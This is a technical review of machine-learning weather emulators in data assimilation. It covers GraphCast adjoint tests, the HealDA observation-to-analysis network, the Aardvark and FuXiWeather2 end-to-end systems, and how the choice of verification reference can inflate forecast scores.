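∇J = B⁻¹ (x − x_b) − Σᵢ Mᵢᵀ Hᵢᵀ R⁻¹ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is the forecast for the time of observation yᵢ, Hᵢ is the derivative of the observation operator, and the matrix Mᵢ describes how a small change at the start alters that forecast. Its transpose, Mᵢᵀ, is the adjoint, which shows which changes at midnight would reduce a misfit at 06:00.

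In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (2024), NOAA scientists Tian, Holdaway and Kleist tested whether the derivatives that software computes automatically for GraphCast make physical sense. They first checked the calculation. Two quantities that should be equal if the adjoint is correct agreed to 15 digits, so any odd behaviour had to come from what GraphCast had learned.

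The researchers then changed the west–east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream, using the ERA5 state for 1 January 2022, and calculated the effect six hours later. In both GraphCast and the physics-based model MPAS, a wave-like response appeared downstream. GraphCast also kept a strong response at the point of the original change, extending above and below it. MPAS showed no such response there, and air in a 60 m/s jet travels about 1,300 km in six hours.

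The adjoint test asked the reverse question: which changes six hours earlier would affect the temperature at that point?

- **Temperature:** MPAS pointed to air upstream. GraphCast pointed only to the same spot, as though the air had not moved.
- **Wind:** The two models gave similar upstream patterns, though GraphCast's was noisier and spread over many levels.
- **Humidity:** GraphCast's sensitivities were about ten times as strong as those of MPAS, with large values above 250 hPa, where the air is extremely dry.

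NeuralGCM produced more realistic upstream patterns, but with noise at some levels. Tian and colleagues attribute the realistic patterns to the model's physical equations and the noise to its neural network.

The humidity comparison is not entirely fair to GraphCast, because the adjoint of MPAS leaves out convection, radiation and other small-scale processes, whereas GraphCast's derivatives include whatever the network has learned about them. The temperature result is harder to explain this way, since wind carries warm air in both models. However, the test covered only one winter day and one location. Toedtli and colleagues point to a 2025 study of Cyclone Xynthia by Baño-Medina and colleagues, in which an emulator's gradients agreed well with those from a physics-based adjoint.

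Two Chinese projects, FengWu-4DVar and FuXi-En4DVar, have shown that 4D-Var can work with an emulator, at least on easy data. Both took their observations from ERA5. FengWu-4DVar ran stably for a year, as the FourCastNet system did with its own synthetic observations. FuXi-En4DVar combines 4D-Var with an ensemble, and Slivinski and colleagues report that its developers consider its corrections physically meaningful.

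These successes are consistent with the adjoint tests. An emulator's gradient is the correct one for making that emulator's forecast fit the observations, even if the atmosphere would respond differently. When the observations come from ERA5 and cover many variables, few unphysical starting states can fit them. With sparse or indirect real data, 4D-Var could find a starting state whose forecast fits the observations only because the emulator responds unrealistically.

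Penny (2026), who heads the weather team at Sofar Ocean, takes a harsher view in the talk *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*. Penny argues that noisy gradients can trap the search for the best state in meaningless local solutions. Penny also dismisses ensembles of emulators as collections of past errors that do not show where today's errors are growing, and favours hybrids such as NeuralGCM. An experiment published seven months later directly tested the claim about ensembles.

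### GraphCast in a realistic assimilation system

In that experiment, Toedtli and colleagues at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research compared GraphCast and MPAS as ensemble models. The experiment covered 15 April to 14 May 2018 and used MPAS-JEDI, a research system similar in structure to those at major weather centres.

| | NOAA test | MPAS-JEDI test |
|---|---|---|
| Job of the emulator | All forecasts in the cycle | Ensemble forecasts only |
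| GraphCast grid | 0.25° | 1° |
| Ensemble members | 80 | 20 |
| Physics-based benchmark | UFS, about 1° | MPAS, 120 km |
| Observations | Surface pressure | Balloons, aircraft, surface pressure, satellite winds, GPS-type signals and microwave radiances |
| Result with GraphCast | Failed; inaccurate when smoothed | As good as the benchmark or better, except near the model top |

GPS-type signals bend as they pass through the atmosphere, by an amount that depends on temperature and humidity. The microwave radiances came from six satellites. According to Toedtli and colleagues, nobody had previously assimilated microwave radiances into an emulator's forecasts with a conventional observation operator.

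GraphCast's output did not include soil moisture, snow, sea ice or sea surface temperature, which the system needed, so the team took them from GFS analyses. The team also had to run MPAS for one minute in every cycle to calculate some other missing quantities. This moved the ensemble's clock forward by four minutes a day, or about two hours over the month, without any visible harm.

GraphCast had a slight advantage in the six-hour forecasts at nearly all latitudes, and the advantage grew slowly during the month. It was largest in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. A poor GraphCast ensemble should have damaged the analysis quickly, because the background error covariance (B) came entirely from the ensemble, with no fixed component. The two ensembles had similar spread, so the advantage did not come from giving the observations more weight overall. Toedtli and colleagues conclude that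 GraphCast's covariances were better.

The scores depend on GFS analyses, which also supplied GraphCast's missing surface fields. This overlap may have helped GraphCast slightly near the ground, but it is unlikely to explain an advantage through most of the atmosphere.

Near the top of the model, results with GraphCast became clearly worse after about two days. Toedtli and colleagues suspect two causes besides the need to extrapolate above GraphCast's highest level: MPAS damps vertical motion near the model top and GraphCast does not, and emulators may respond unrealistically to changes near their upper boundary.

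They also repeated the single-observation test at the end of the month, using a temperature reading over the North Pacific that was 1 degree warmer than the forecast. Both ensembles responded with a clockwise circulation at and above the warm air, which fits the usual relationship between temperature and wind. Only the MPAS ensemble also produced a weak opposite circulation underneath. Some of that difference could be due to chance, since the ensembles had only 20 members. The GraphCast ensemble showed no small-scale noise or weakening correlations.

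### What remains of the 2024 finding

The new study overturns the broad conclusion that emulators such as GraphCast cannot supply useful covariances for assimilation. It also counts against Penny's claim about ensembles, because an ensemble that contained only typical past errors should not have outperformed one that followed the errors of the day. It does not show that GraphCast can do what NOAA tested, which was to run an assimilation cycle by itself.

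The most important difference is that MPAS produced the main forecast, and each cycle reset the GraphCast ensemble's average to the main analysis, so any fault in that average lasted six hours at most. In NOAA's test, such faults stayed in the system and grew. Interpolation between the two models' grids may also have removed some small-scale noise. The wider range of observations helped too, because the system no longer had to correct wind and temperature errors through their correlation with surface pressure.

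Toedtli and colleagues call NOAA's failed runs "the exception rather than the norm", citing the stable cycles with ClimaX, FengWu and the smoothed GraphCast. But stability alone does not show that a model works well in data assimilation. The smoothed GraphCast had more than twice the UFS's error, and ClimaX needed unusually large inflation factors in one of its two experiments. The ClimaX and FengWu experiments also assimilated wind and temperature directly, so they did not repeat NOAA's test.

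Two further experiments would help narrow down what went wrong in NOAA's test. One would use GraphCast in both roles, which has not been tried. The other would keep the present MPAS-JEDI setup but assimilate only surface pressure. If GraphCast's correlations with the upper air stayed strong in that second experiment, the fault in NOAA's test would lie mainly in the average forecast. If they weakened again, the large number of observations in 2018 must have hidden the weakness.

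The successful arrangement is already useful for a centre that intends to keep its physics-based model. The ensemble of parallel assimilations used the largest share of ECMWF's assimilation computing in the 2018 breakdown. Emulator forecasts take little computing, so they could reduce that share or allow many more members. The centre would still need to process the observations, calculate the analysis and run a physics-based forecast in every cycle.

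## HealDA, a neural network that produces the starting state

In the MPAS-JEDI experiment, GraphCast ran the ensemble while a conventional scheme calculated the analysis. HealDA is instead a neural network that calculates the analysis itself, directly from observations. An existing emulator then makes the forecast from that analysis without retraining. Gupta and colleagues developed HealDA at NVIDIA, NOAA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

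A few months earlier, Frolov, Slivinski and colleagues (2025), from the same three organisations, had sketched a more ambitious plan in *Towards end-to-end machine learning models that combine forecast with data assimilation*. They proposed adjusting the assimilation, the forecast and the products for users together, as one system. HealDA is trained separately, which is useful for research. If the same emulator runs once from HealDA and once from ERA5, any difference between the forecasts comes from the starting state.

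### From measurements to a global state

HealDA produces an analysis in five steps:

1. **Collection.** It takes in observations from 21 hours before the analysis time to 3 hours after it, about 10 million numbers in all. They come from microwave sounders on satellites, GPS-type signals, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, buoys and satellite estimates of wind. There are no infrared data.
2. **Encoding.** Five small networks, one for each of four types of microwave sounder and one for everything else, turn each measurement into a list of 32 numbers. They also use its position, time, height or pressure and, for satellites, the viewing angle.
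3. **Aggregation.** HealDA averages the lists that fall in the same grid cell, keeping different satellites and channels apart. The grid has 49,152 cells of equal area, each about 100 km across (roughly one degree). A marker distinguishes an empty cell from a reading of zero.
4. **Combination.** A transformer, a type of network in which every part of the globe can influence every other part, merges the results from the five encoders.
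5. **Output.** The transformer produces 74 fields: two wind components, temperature, humidity and geopotential at 13 levels, plus nine surface fields.

Gupta and colleagues trained HealDA to produce the ERA5 state for the same hour. They used data from 2000 to 2021 for training and kept 2022 for testing. Training took about eight days on eight GPUs.

HealDA computes the starting state as x_a = g(y), where y is the set of observations and g is the network. The conventional formula also needs a background, an observation operator and estimates of the errors. HealDA has to learn any of this information it needs from pairs of observations and ERA5 states. It also has to learn to correct instrument biases, because the team used observations without NOAA's bias corrections.

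The coarse grid makes the task easier. One analysis has about 3.6 million values, so HealDA has nearly three measurements for each value, though many of them are hours old. A GraphCast state, by contrast, has many more values than ECMWF has observations.

Because HealDA doesn't use a background forecast, it has no information from observations more than 21 hours old. Other learned systems, such as FuXi Weather, use one. Gupta and colleagues tried adding one to HealDA, but even after much tuning it reduced the analysis error by only about 10 percent, and they left it out to keep the system simple.

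### How close the analyses come to ERA5

In 2022, HealDA's 500 hPa geopotential typically differed from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², or about 5 m in height. The HRES analysis differed from ERA5 by about half as much. For winds and upper-level temperatures, HealDA's differences were 50 to 100 percent larger than those of HRES. The gap narrowed towards the ground and was much smaller between 850 and 1000 hPa.

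The difference between HRES and ERA5 probably understates the true error of both, since ECMWF makes them from much the same observations with related systems. It is still a fair target for HealDA, because a network trained to reproduce ERA5 should come closer to it than a separate analysis does. HealDA is mostly no closer to ERA5 than HRES is.

Geopotential is the hardest field for HealDA to estimate because HealDA has to infer it from temperature, humidity and the balance between pressure and wind. Microwave sounders constrain temperature and humidity more directly. Some of the good agreement near the surface is misleading because HealDA smooths out small features, which lowers the average error.

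### Forecasts from HealDA

Gupta and colleagues ran three emulators from HealDA and from ERA5 at 128 starting times in 2022. They put both starting states on the one-degree grid and used only 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when ERA5 has no extra hours of observations. The main emulator was FourCastNet 3, a version that produces ensembles. They also compared its forecasts from HealDA with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using starts at 00:00 and 12:00. All the scores in this table use ERA5 as the reference:

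| Forecast from HealDA | Compared with | Loss of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3, 16 members | Same emulator from ERA5 | Up to 12–18 hours |
| Aurora | Same emulator from ERA5 | About 12 hours |
| FengWu | Same emulator from ERA5 | About 18–24 hours |
| FourCastNet 3, 16 members | ECMWF's 50-member ensemble | Less than 24 hours |

In five-day forecasts started from HealDA, the FourCastNet 3 ensemble average had an error of 325 m²/s² in 500 hPa geopotential, compared with 280 for ECMWF's ensemble average. Replacing FourCastNet 3 with Atlas, a newer NVIDIA emulator, reduced the error to 308. At one day, Atlas made almost no difference (66 instead of 67, compared with 47 for ECMWF). A better emulator can therefore remove part of the extra error later in the forecast, but the error on the first day depends mainly on the analysis.

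Pangu-Weather did not work with these starting states. Its forecasts were unstable for the first three six-hour steps, even when they started from ERA5 on the one-degree grid, so the coarse grid caused the instability rather than HealDA's errors. The coarser grid reduced the other three emulators' lead time by less than about three hours.

### Whether the errors grow faster

A forecast could be poorer because the starting state contains more error, or because the state is so unlike the emulator's training data that the error grows faster. In the error-growth relation from the first section, more initial error would increase ‖δx(0)‖, and faster growth would increase δλ.

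If errors double every day, a loss of 12 to 18 hours means an initial error 1.4 to 1.7 times as large. HealDA's geopotential is about twice as far from ERA5 as the HRES analysis is, which would mean a loss of about a day. This roughly matches the gap to ECMWF's ensemble, which is just under a day. This is only a rough check, because the two ensembles also use different forecast models.

Comparing errors at two lead times better distinguishes a larger starting error from faster error growth. Suppose forecasts started from HealDA have 1.5 times the error of forecasts started from ERA5 after 48 hours. After 72 hours, the ratio is still 1.5 if both errors double every 24 hours, but it rises to about 1.72 if the HealDA error doubles every 20 hours instead.

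Gupta and colleagues made this comparison separately for weather features of different sizes, using FourCastNet 3. The ratio between the errors from the two starting states was about the same at 48 and 72 hours, so the errors grew at the same rate. The ensemble's spread was also almost identical with either one. FourCastNet 3 soon restored the small-scale variation that HealDA had smoothed away, and the forecasts started from HealDA then had as much fine detail as those started from ERA5.

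HealDA's excess error over ECMWF's analysis is concentrated in features around 2,000 km long, the size of the highs and lows that control the weather over several days. This is true even for 850 hPa temperature, for which the two analyses have about the same total error. At wavelengths below about 270 km, HealDA has the smaller error for every variable except geopotential, but only because its fields are smoother. Two analyses with the same RMSE can therefore lead to forecasts of different quality.

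The large-scale errors were much smaller in 2021, a training year, than in 2022. HealDA had evidently memorised some large weather patterns instead of learning how to infer them. Twenty years contain only about 7,300 days, a small number of examples for a network with 330 million parameters. An emulator has an easier task because the weather at a given place over six hours depends mostly on conditions within about 1,000 km, so each global state provides some 500 nearly separate examples instead of one. Gupta and colleagues think that more training data would help most and that ERA5 alone may not contain enough.

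### Adjusting the analysis to the emulator

A later experiment suggests that the match between analysis and emulator may matter too. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, started several emulators from ERA5, HealDA and the GFS analysis. Brenowitz also worked on HealDA. For Aurora, the average errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface over 24 forecasts from 2023, in metres and measured against ERA5, were:

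| Starting state | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 6.0 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 79.1 |
| HealDA | 10.4 | 23.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| GFS analysis | 12.2 | 24.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 |
| HealDA, adjusted | 5.3 | 18.1 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| GFS analysis, adjusted | 6.6 | 19.4 | 62.6 | 82.0 |

Aurora's forecasts were better for the first few days when they started from HealDA's output than from the operational GFS analysis, but not by day 7. The choice of reference may partly explain the early advantage, because HealDA and Aurora were both trained on ERA5, while the GFS analysis was not derived from it.

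The adjusted versions come from a method called DADA. It takes the analysis from six hours earlier, runs Aurora to the analysis time and six hours beyond, and compares the results with real observations. It then changes the earlier state to reduce the mismatch and repeats this 100 times. The method resembles 4D-Var without the term that penalises distance from the background.

Seo and colleagues interpret the improvement mainly as a better fit between the starting state and the emulator. But DADA also adds observations, some from as late as nine hours after the analysis time, so it may also make the starting state more accurate. When they adjusted GFS states using only observations from around the analysis time, the day-1 error fell to 9.2 m, compared with 6.6 m when they included the later ones. Nearly half of the gain depended on the later data, and a live forecast would have to wait for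 those data to use them. Whatever the cause, Aurora's forecasts improved when HealDA's analysis was the background for another round of assimilation.

### Missing instruments and run time

The 2022 observations were missing data from some microwave sounders for periods of up to several weeks, probably because of errors in preparing the archive. During these gaps, HealDA's errors rose by about 5 to 10 percent for most fields and varied more for geopotential. A conventional system would still have used its background forecast, which HealDA does not have.

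Gupta and colleagues also found that two of HealDA's inputs, the temperatures and humidities that the archive listed alongside the GPS-type signals, came from NOAA's background forecast rather than from measurements. The forecast values had been interpolated to the places where the signals passed. The original HealDA had therefore received part of a physics-based forecast, although it was designed to exclude one.

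To measure the effect, the researchers removed these values together with the satellite wind estimates, some of which also rely on short forecasts. The error in 500 hPa geopotential rose from 46.6 to 51.6 m²/s². Fine-tuning the network without these inputs reduced the error to 49.3, so nearly half of the increase had occurred because the network wasn't trained to work without them. Forecasts from the fine-tuned version lost another three to six hours of lead time but stayed within a day of those from ERA5.

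Faulty instruments may be a bigger problem than missing ones. HealDA's quality control rejects only impossible or implausible values, such as a microwave radiance equivalent to more than 400 kelvin. Readings from a sensor that had drifted half a degree too warm would pass this check, and HealDA has no background forecast to compare them with.

HealDA takes 0.07 seconds to produce an analysis on one graphics processor, plus about 0.7 seconds to load the data. Gupta and colleagues compare this with ECMWF's ensemble of analyses, which takes roughly an hour on about 1,800 computer nodes. That ensemble provides many finer analyses and an estimate of their uncertainty, while HealDA provides one coarse analysis. Starting from a single analysis leaves the FourCastNet 3 ensemble with too little spread early in the forecast. HealDA's time also excludes earlier processing by NOAA's assimilation software.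 NVIDIA's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026), which accompanies the model's public release, reports that this software had already thinned the observations to one-degree spacing.

Computing the starting state faster does not shorten the three-hour wait for the last observations. HealDA can run without them because each measurement has its own timestamp, but the forecast then loses about three hours of useful range, which roughly offsets the benefit of getting it three hours sooner.

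### How the choice of reference changes the score

Weather centres often score a forecast against their own later analysis. This is the World Meteorological Organization's standard for physics-based models, but a learned system can get a better score by blurring its output.

Suppose the true humidity at four neighbouring points is 6, 2, 6 and 2 g/kg. A sharp analysis reproduces these values, and a blurred one gives 4 at every point. Two forecasts then receive these RMSE scores:

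| Forecast | Against the sharp analysis | Against the blurred analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 2, 6 (right contrast, wrong places) | 4 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 (no contrast) | 2 | 0 |

Both forecasts score better when compared with the blurred analysis. A system that blurs its analysis and its forecast equally gets a perfect score even though it misses every wet and dry spot.

The same thing happened with real forecasts. When FourCastNet 3's forecasts of humidity at 700 hPa were scored against ERA5, those started from HealDA were about 18 hours of lead time behind those started from ERA5. When Gupta and colleagues scored the forecasts against HealDA's smoother analysis instead, every system, including ECMWF's, appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time. Geopotential scores hardly changed, because geopotential has little fine detail for smoothing to remove.

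Letting one system use later observations has a smaller effect. The six extra hours of observations in ERA5's midnight and noon states gave FourCastNet 3 about three to six hours of extra lead time. If errors double every day, six extra hours of lead time means 16 percent lower error, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

These problems make it hard to judge Huracan, a learned system from Microsoft. *Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first learned system running from observations to forecast to match the accuracy of ECMWF's ensemble. Unlike HealDA, it keeps a background, in the form of its own previous states. Its assimilation network combines these with new observations, including infrared data, and 48 parallel copies supply the starting states for an ensemble. In 100 test forecasts from 2024, Huracan's CRPS was better than ECMWF's or within 2 percent of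 it for 526 of 697 combinations of variable and lead time.

That test scored each system against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues point out that all of Huracan's published scores were computed this way, which they call misleading for networks that tend to blur. Huracan's reference is the average of its 48 analyses, which is smoother than any one of them and, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, slightly smoother than ECMWF's analysis. Huracan did best on temperature and humidity and was slightly behind on geopotential, the pattern a smoother reference would produce.

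Ni and colleagues do not answer this criticism in their paper, nor do they give scores against ERA5, which would help to settle it. They do note, in Huracan's favour, that ECMWF's midnight analysis uses observations up to 03:00 and Huracan's does not. They also report much better results for 2017, a training year, than for 2024, so Huracan seems to have the same memorisation problem as HealDA, even though it uses a background.

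ERA5 is not a neutral reference for these networks either. For one-day forecasts of 2-metre temperature, FourCastNet 3 started from HealDA's analysis had a slightly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble when both were scored against ERA5 (0.39 against 0.41 degrees). When each system was scored against its own analysis, both had a CRPS of 0.30 degrees.

Scoring against observations that the system has not used avoids both problems. *Accurate and Efficient Hybrid-Ensemble Atmospheric Data Assimilation in Latent Space* (2026) tested a different learned scheme this way, withholding 10 percent of the surface and balloon measurements. The scheme's analyses matched these withheld measurements better than ERA5 did for 34 of 69 variables. This kind of test is most informative where there are many stations and much less so over the open ocean, where most tropical cyclones develop.

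### Cyclones and other small, intense systems

Gupta and colleagues report global averages but no separate test of tropical cyclones or other extremes. HealDA's grid alone limits how well it can represent small, intense storms. For example, a compact cyclone might have a central pressure of 940 hPa, 70 hPa below its surroundings, with the deficit following a bell curve that falls to 37 percent of its peak 50 km from the centre. The average pressure in a HealDA cell centred on the storm would be about 971 hPa, which is 31 hPa higher than the central pressure. Users interpolate the analysis to a quarter-degree grid before starting an emulator, but this does not recover the missing depth.

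The training target, ERA5, makes cyclones weaker still. *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5* (2026) finds signs of weaker storm activity in the inner cores of ERA5's cyclones than in those of JRA-3Q, a Japanese reanalysis. JRA-3Q inserts an artificial three-dimensional vortex based on each storm's reported pressure, which in some cases turns a barely visible disturbance into an organised cyclone within six hours. A network trained on JRA-3Q might learn stronger storms, but part of their structure would come from the inserted vortex. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) also attribute the weak cyclones in emulator forecasts to biases in reanalysis data, and use physics-based simulations to correct the intensity.

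HealDA also can't carry a storm forward from one analysis to the next. In the FourCastNet experiment, the background restored some of Typhoon Mawar's strength between widely spaced observations. HealDA has to reconstruct each storm from a single day of data, some of it from when the storm was hundreds of kilometres away. Huracan does have a background, but in a comparison of starting states for October 2024, Hurricane Kirk looked smoother in Huracan's analysis. Ni and colleagues suggest that ERA5's coarser resolution may have contributed to this.

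Cyclone track forecasts may also be less accurate, because HealDA's excess error is greatest in the large weather systems that steer cyclones, and Pangu-Weather's tracks in Guangdong depended heavily on the analysis. The grid is fine enough for track forecasts, since the circle that Li and colleagues used to calculate the steering flow contains about 300 HealDA cells.

A coarse analysis may be less of an obstacle to forecasting storm intensity than it seems. The smaller version of WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned storm strength from best tracks, does well on a similarly coarse grid. HealDA may distort storms differently than ECMWF's analyses do, so it would be useful to start such a model from HealDA's analyses and score its forecasts against best tracks.

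## Aardvark Weather and FuXiWeather2, learned systems that run from observations to forecast

HealDA produces only the analysis and leaves the forecast to an existing emulator, whereas Aardvark Weather and FuXiWeather2 produce both. Aardvark, from the University of Cambridge and several partners, builds each analysis from scratch using recent observations, as HealDA does. FuXiWeather2, from the Shanghai Academy of Artificial Intelligence for Science and Fudan University, corrects its own previous forecast, as conventional assimilation does. Once running, neither needs an analysis from a weather centre.

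### How Aardvark works

Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, built Aardvark from three networks:

1. **Encoder.** It turns observations into an analysis of 24 variables on a 1.5-degree grid, whose points are 167 km apart at the equator.
2. **Processor.** It advances the analysis one day at a time, for up to ten days. Each day has its own network, which the team trained on the output of the one before.
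3. **Decoder.** It converts the gridded forecast into temperature and wind speed at individual weather stations.

One Aardvark state has only about 0.7 million values, compared with 236 million for GraphCast.

The encoder uses reports from about 8,700 land stations, 1,375 balloon sites, and ships and buoys. It also uses satellite measurements of microwave and infrared radiation and of radar echoes from the sea surface. These make up about 8 percent of the observations available to conventional systems. Satellites in low orbits need about a day to cover the globe, so the encoder accepts their data from the previous 24 hours. It uses nothing measured after the start of the forecast, whereas the HRES analysis includes three later hours of data. If errors double every day, those three hours make the starting error of HRES about 8 percent smaller.

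When Allen and colleagues retrained the encoder without satellite data, every variable became much less accurate. Microwave and infrared sounders in low orbits mattered most. Measurements from stations, ships and balloons mattered most for the surface variables, and also improved the accuracy of geopotential more than the team expected.

The team trained the system on data from before 2018 and tested it on data from 2018. Training the whole system took about 100 GPU hours, and a complete forecast takes about one second on four GPUs.

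### Aardvark's scores and the effect of smoothing

Measured against ERA5, Aardvark matched or beat the GFS at most lead times for the main variables, except 500 hPa geopotential. It came close to HRES for most of these variables, with larger errors at short lead times and high in the atmosphere. Gupta and colleagues object that Aardvark matches or beats HRES only at the longest lead times, when its fields are visibly smoothed. Allen and colleagues acknowledge the smoothing and attribute it to training for low error several days ahead. They argue that other measures, such as correlation with observed departures from normal, show useful skill even at long range.

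A later study of Aardvark, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026), suggests that both points have merit. It turned Aardvark into an ensemble and measured how much the forecasts would help someone deciding whether to pay for protection against unusually high or low values. A score of 0 means a forecast is no more help than knowing the local climate, and 1 means it is perfect. At day ten, the original Aardvark scored at most 0.07 and the ensemble reached 0.32. Part of this difference arises because a single forecast can only give a yes or a no. Still, Aardvark's single ten-day forecast was not much use as a warning of unusual weather, even though its RMSE was close to that of HRES.

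The station forecasts are a better test, because Allen and colleagues scored them against real thermometers and wind gauges. They compared Aardvark with HRES after correcting HRES for each station's usual errors:

| Region | Aardvark's temperature forecasts | Aardvark's wind speed forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, without Alaska and Hawaii | Competitive | Less accurate |
| Europe | Competitive | Similar for four days, then better |
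| West Africa | Better at all lead times | Generally better |
| Pacific | Better at all lead times | Slightly worse |

In the United States, Aardvark's local temperature forecasts were also as accurate as the National Weather Service's, which draw on more than 30 models and forecasters' judgement. Its wind forecasts were clearly more accurate than the Service's. However, the correction to HRES was simple, and some national services have better ones. A forecast that avoids extremes can also have a low average error at a station, so smoothing still gives some advantage in this test.

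The team then tuned all three networks together for particular regions, which reduced one-day temperature errors by 3 to 6 percent. The tuned version that the team released covers only one lead time, and Almeida and colleagues could not reproduce the published station scores with it.

### How FuXiWeather2 makes an analysis

FuXiWeather2 works on a quarter-degree grid with 13 levels. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, describe its six-hour cycle with two equations:

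x_a(t) = A(x_b(t), y(t)),

x_b(t + 6 h) = F(x_a(t − 6 h), x_a(t)).

The assimilation network A combines the background x_b with the observations y to produce an analysis. The forecast network F takes the two latest analyses and produces the next background. Running F repeatedly on its own output gives the ten-day forecast. The system has no observation operator and no background error covariance, so A must learn from examples how much weight to give each source.

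The observations come from microwave and infrared sounders, GPS-type signals, balloons, land stations, ships and buoys. Most can be taken up to five hours after the analysis time, so a live midnight analysis using all the data could not run before 05:00. The two extra hours of data, compared with HRES, reduce initial error by about 6 percent.

Before the observations reach the network, the system places them on the grid and fills nearby gaps with weighted averages. An observation d grid points away has the weight

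w = (R² − d²) / (R² + d²), with R = 10.

If one satellite reading of 250 kelvin lies three points from an empty cell and another of 256 kelvin lies eight points away, their weights are 0.83 and 0.22, and the cell is filled with their weighted average, 251.2 kelvin. The network also receives a separate input showing how much nearby data support each filled value, so it can distinguish these values from real measurements.

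The quality control identifies statistical outliers without comparing observations with the background. For everything except satellite radiances, it rejects values more than four standard deviations from the average for their latitude zone. This could remove correct measurements from a cyclone. For example, if one wind component has a standard deviation of 5 m/s at tropical ships and buoys, the check discards any report more than 20 m/s from the average.

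### Training the two networks together

A system that uses a background can fail because its training conditions differ from its working conditions. If A learns with accurate backgrounds that started from ERA5, it will trust the background too much when it later receives poorer ones from its own cycle. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in stages:

- **Separate training.** F learned from 37 years of ERA5. A learned to reproduce ERA5 from observations and from backgrounds between 6 and 180 hours old, so it met errors of many sizes.
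- **Joint training.** The two networks ran through four cycles in a row, each using the other's output, and training penalised the errors of every analysis and background.
- **Longer forecasts.** F then trained on sequences of up to 20 steps, or five days.

In the joint stage, one penalty measures how far the analyses and backgrounds are from ERA5, and a second measures how far they are from balloon, station and ship readings. The second penalty has a weight of 0.2 at the surface, but it averages over only the grid cells that contain a reading, while the ERA5 penalty averages over the whole globe. If 10,000 cells contain a surface reading, each reading counts about 20 times as much as the ERA5 value in the same cell. Above the 500 hPa level the weight is only 0.02, so ERA5 has more influence there.

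Some of the satellite instruments were too new to have a long record, so Xu and colleagues simulated their measurements for 2018 to 2022 by applying physical formulas to ERA5. Training on the simulated data made the analyses more accurate, but it also changed which instruments seemed important. When the team withheld the GPS-type signals from a version trained only on real data, the analysis lost little accuracy. The version trained with simulated data lost much more because it had learned to rely on those signals, perhaps too heavily, since the simulated data lacked realistic errors. The accuracy a learned system loses when an instrument is withheld therefore depends on how the system was trained as well as on the instrument.

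### Errors compared with ECMWF's

Xu and colleagues started the cycle on 20 June 2023 from fields of zeros, let it settle for ten days, and tested it for a year from 1 July. Because HRES and FuXiWeather2 had both assimilated the balloon and station data, the team compared their 12-hour forecasts, rather than their analyses, with those measurements. FuXiWeather2 had smaller errors than HRES near the surface and in the lower atmosphere, and larger errors higher up. The team suggests that FuXiWeather2 had too few high-altitude observations, such as winds measured by tracking clouds.

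Two further tests support the result for the lower atmosphere. Below the 300 hPa level, FuXiWeather2's analyses agreed better with GPS-type measurements from a commercial provider than those of HRES, the GFS or ERA5 did. None of the systems had used these measurements. Xu and colleagues also ran the same emulator once from ERA5 and once from FuXiWeather2's analyses. The 12-hour forecasts started from FuXiWeather2's analyses were more accurate at the surface and below the 850 hPa level, although ERA5 had used later observations.

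This is stronger evidence than HealDA's closeness to ERA5, but some of the advantage may be local. The network trained on readings from many of the same stations, so it may have learned corrections that do not apply where there are no stations. A smooth analysis can also have a low RMSE against independent measurements.

In ten-day forecasts, FuXiWeather2 had a lower RMSE than HRES for 91 percent of 2,760 combinations of variable and lead time when each system was scored against its own analysis, and for 85 percent when both were scored against ERA5. The choice of reference helped FuXiWeather2 but does not explain most of its lead. During the first day, HRES was still better against ERA5 for most variables above the lowest levels. FuXiWeather2's forecasts also vary less than HRES's, and the team expects them to underestimate extremes.

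The first version was much weaker at short range. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used five microwave instruments and GPS-type signals, with no balloons or surface stations. Compared with 42-hour forecasts started from ERA5, its analyses had about the same errors in temperature, wind and geopotential at high levels and larger errors at 850 hPa. Its humidity analyses were more accurate than the forecasts at 300 and 500 hPa.

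| 500 hPa geopotential | FuXi Weather | FuXiWeather2 | HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time when it overtakes HRES | 7.75 days | About 3 days | – |
| Length of useful forecast | 9.50 days | 9.75 days | 9.25 days |

A forecast counts as useful here as long as its departures from normal correlate at 0.6 or higher with the observed ones. Both versions were tested on nearly the same year, but the first was scored against ERA5 and the second against its own analyses, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The lengths of the useful forecasts show little of the difference between the two analyses, which matters more in the first few days.

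Sun, Zhong and colleagues also report that the first version, FuXi Weather, beat HRES in central Africa at almost every lead time and had useful skill for ten days, compared with about two for HRES. However, central Africa has so few observations that ERA5 depends heavily on its own forecast model there, and only FuXi Weather was scored against ERA5. Aardvark's temperature results in West Africa are better evidence that learned systems can help such regions, because they come from real weather stations.

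### Whether to use a background

Mapping observations directly to a state is simpler than cycling, in which a network takes its own earlier output as input. Allen and colleagues chose the direct approach because cycling networks are hard to train. FuXiWeather2's joint training used 32 graphics processors, and each copy of the system had to be split across four of them to fit in memory. A bad batch of observations also stops affecting a direct system within about a day, while the errors can persist in a cycling system.

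A background adds information from older observations, so it helps less when the direct system already uses observations from a longer period. Suppose instruments measure one place every six hours with equal accuracy, the forecast model is perfect and errors double every day. A day-old measurement then provides a quarter as much information as a new one, and a four-day-old measurement provides 1/256 as much. A system that uses the last 24 hours of measurements has 75 percent of the available information, so adding a perfect background reduces its analysis error by about 13 percent. A system that uses only the last two measurements has 50 percent, and a perfect background reduces its error by about 29 percent.

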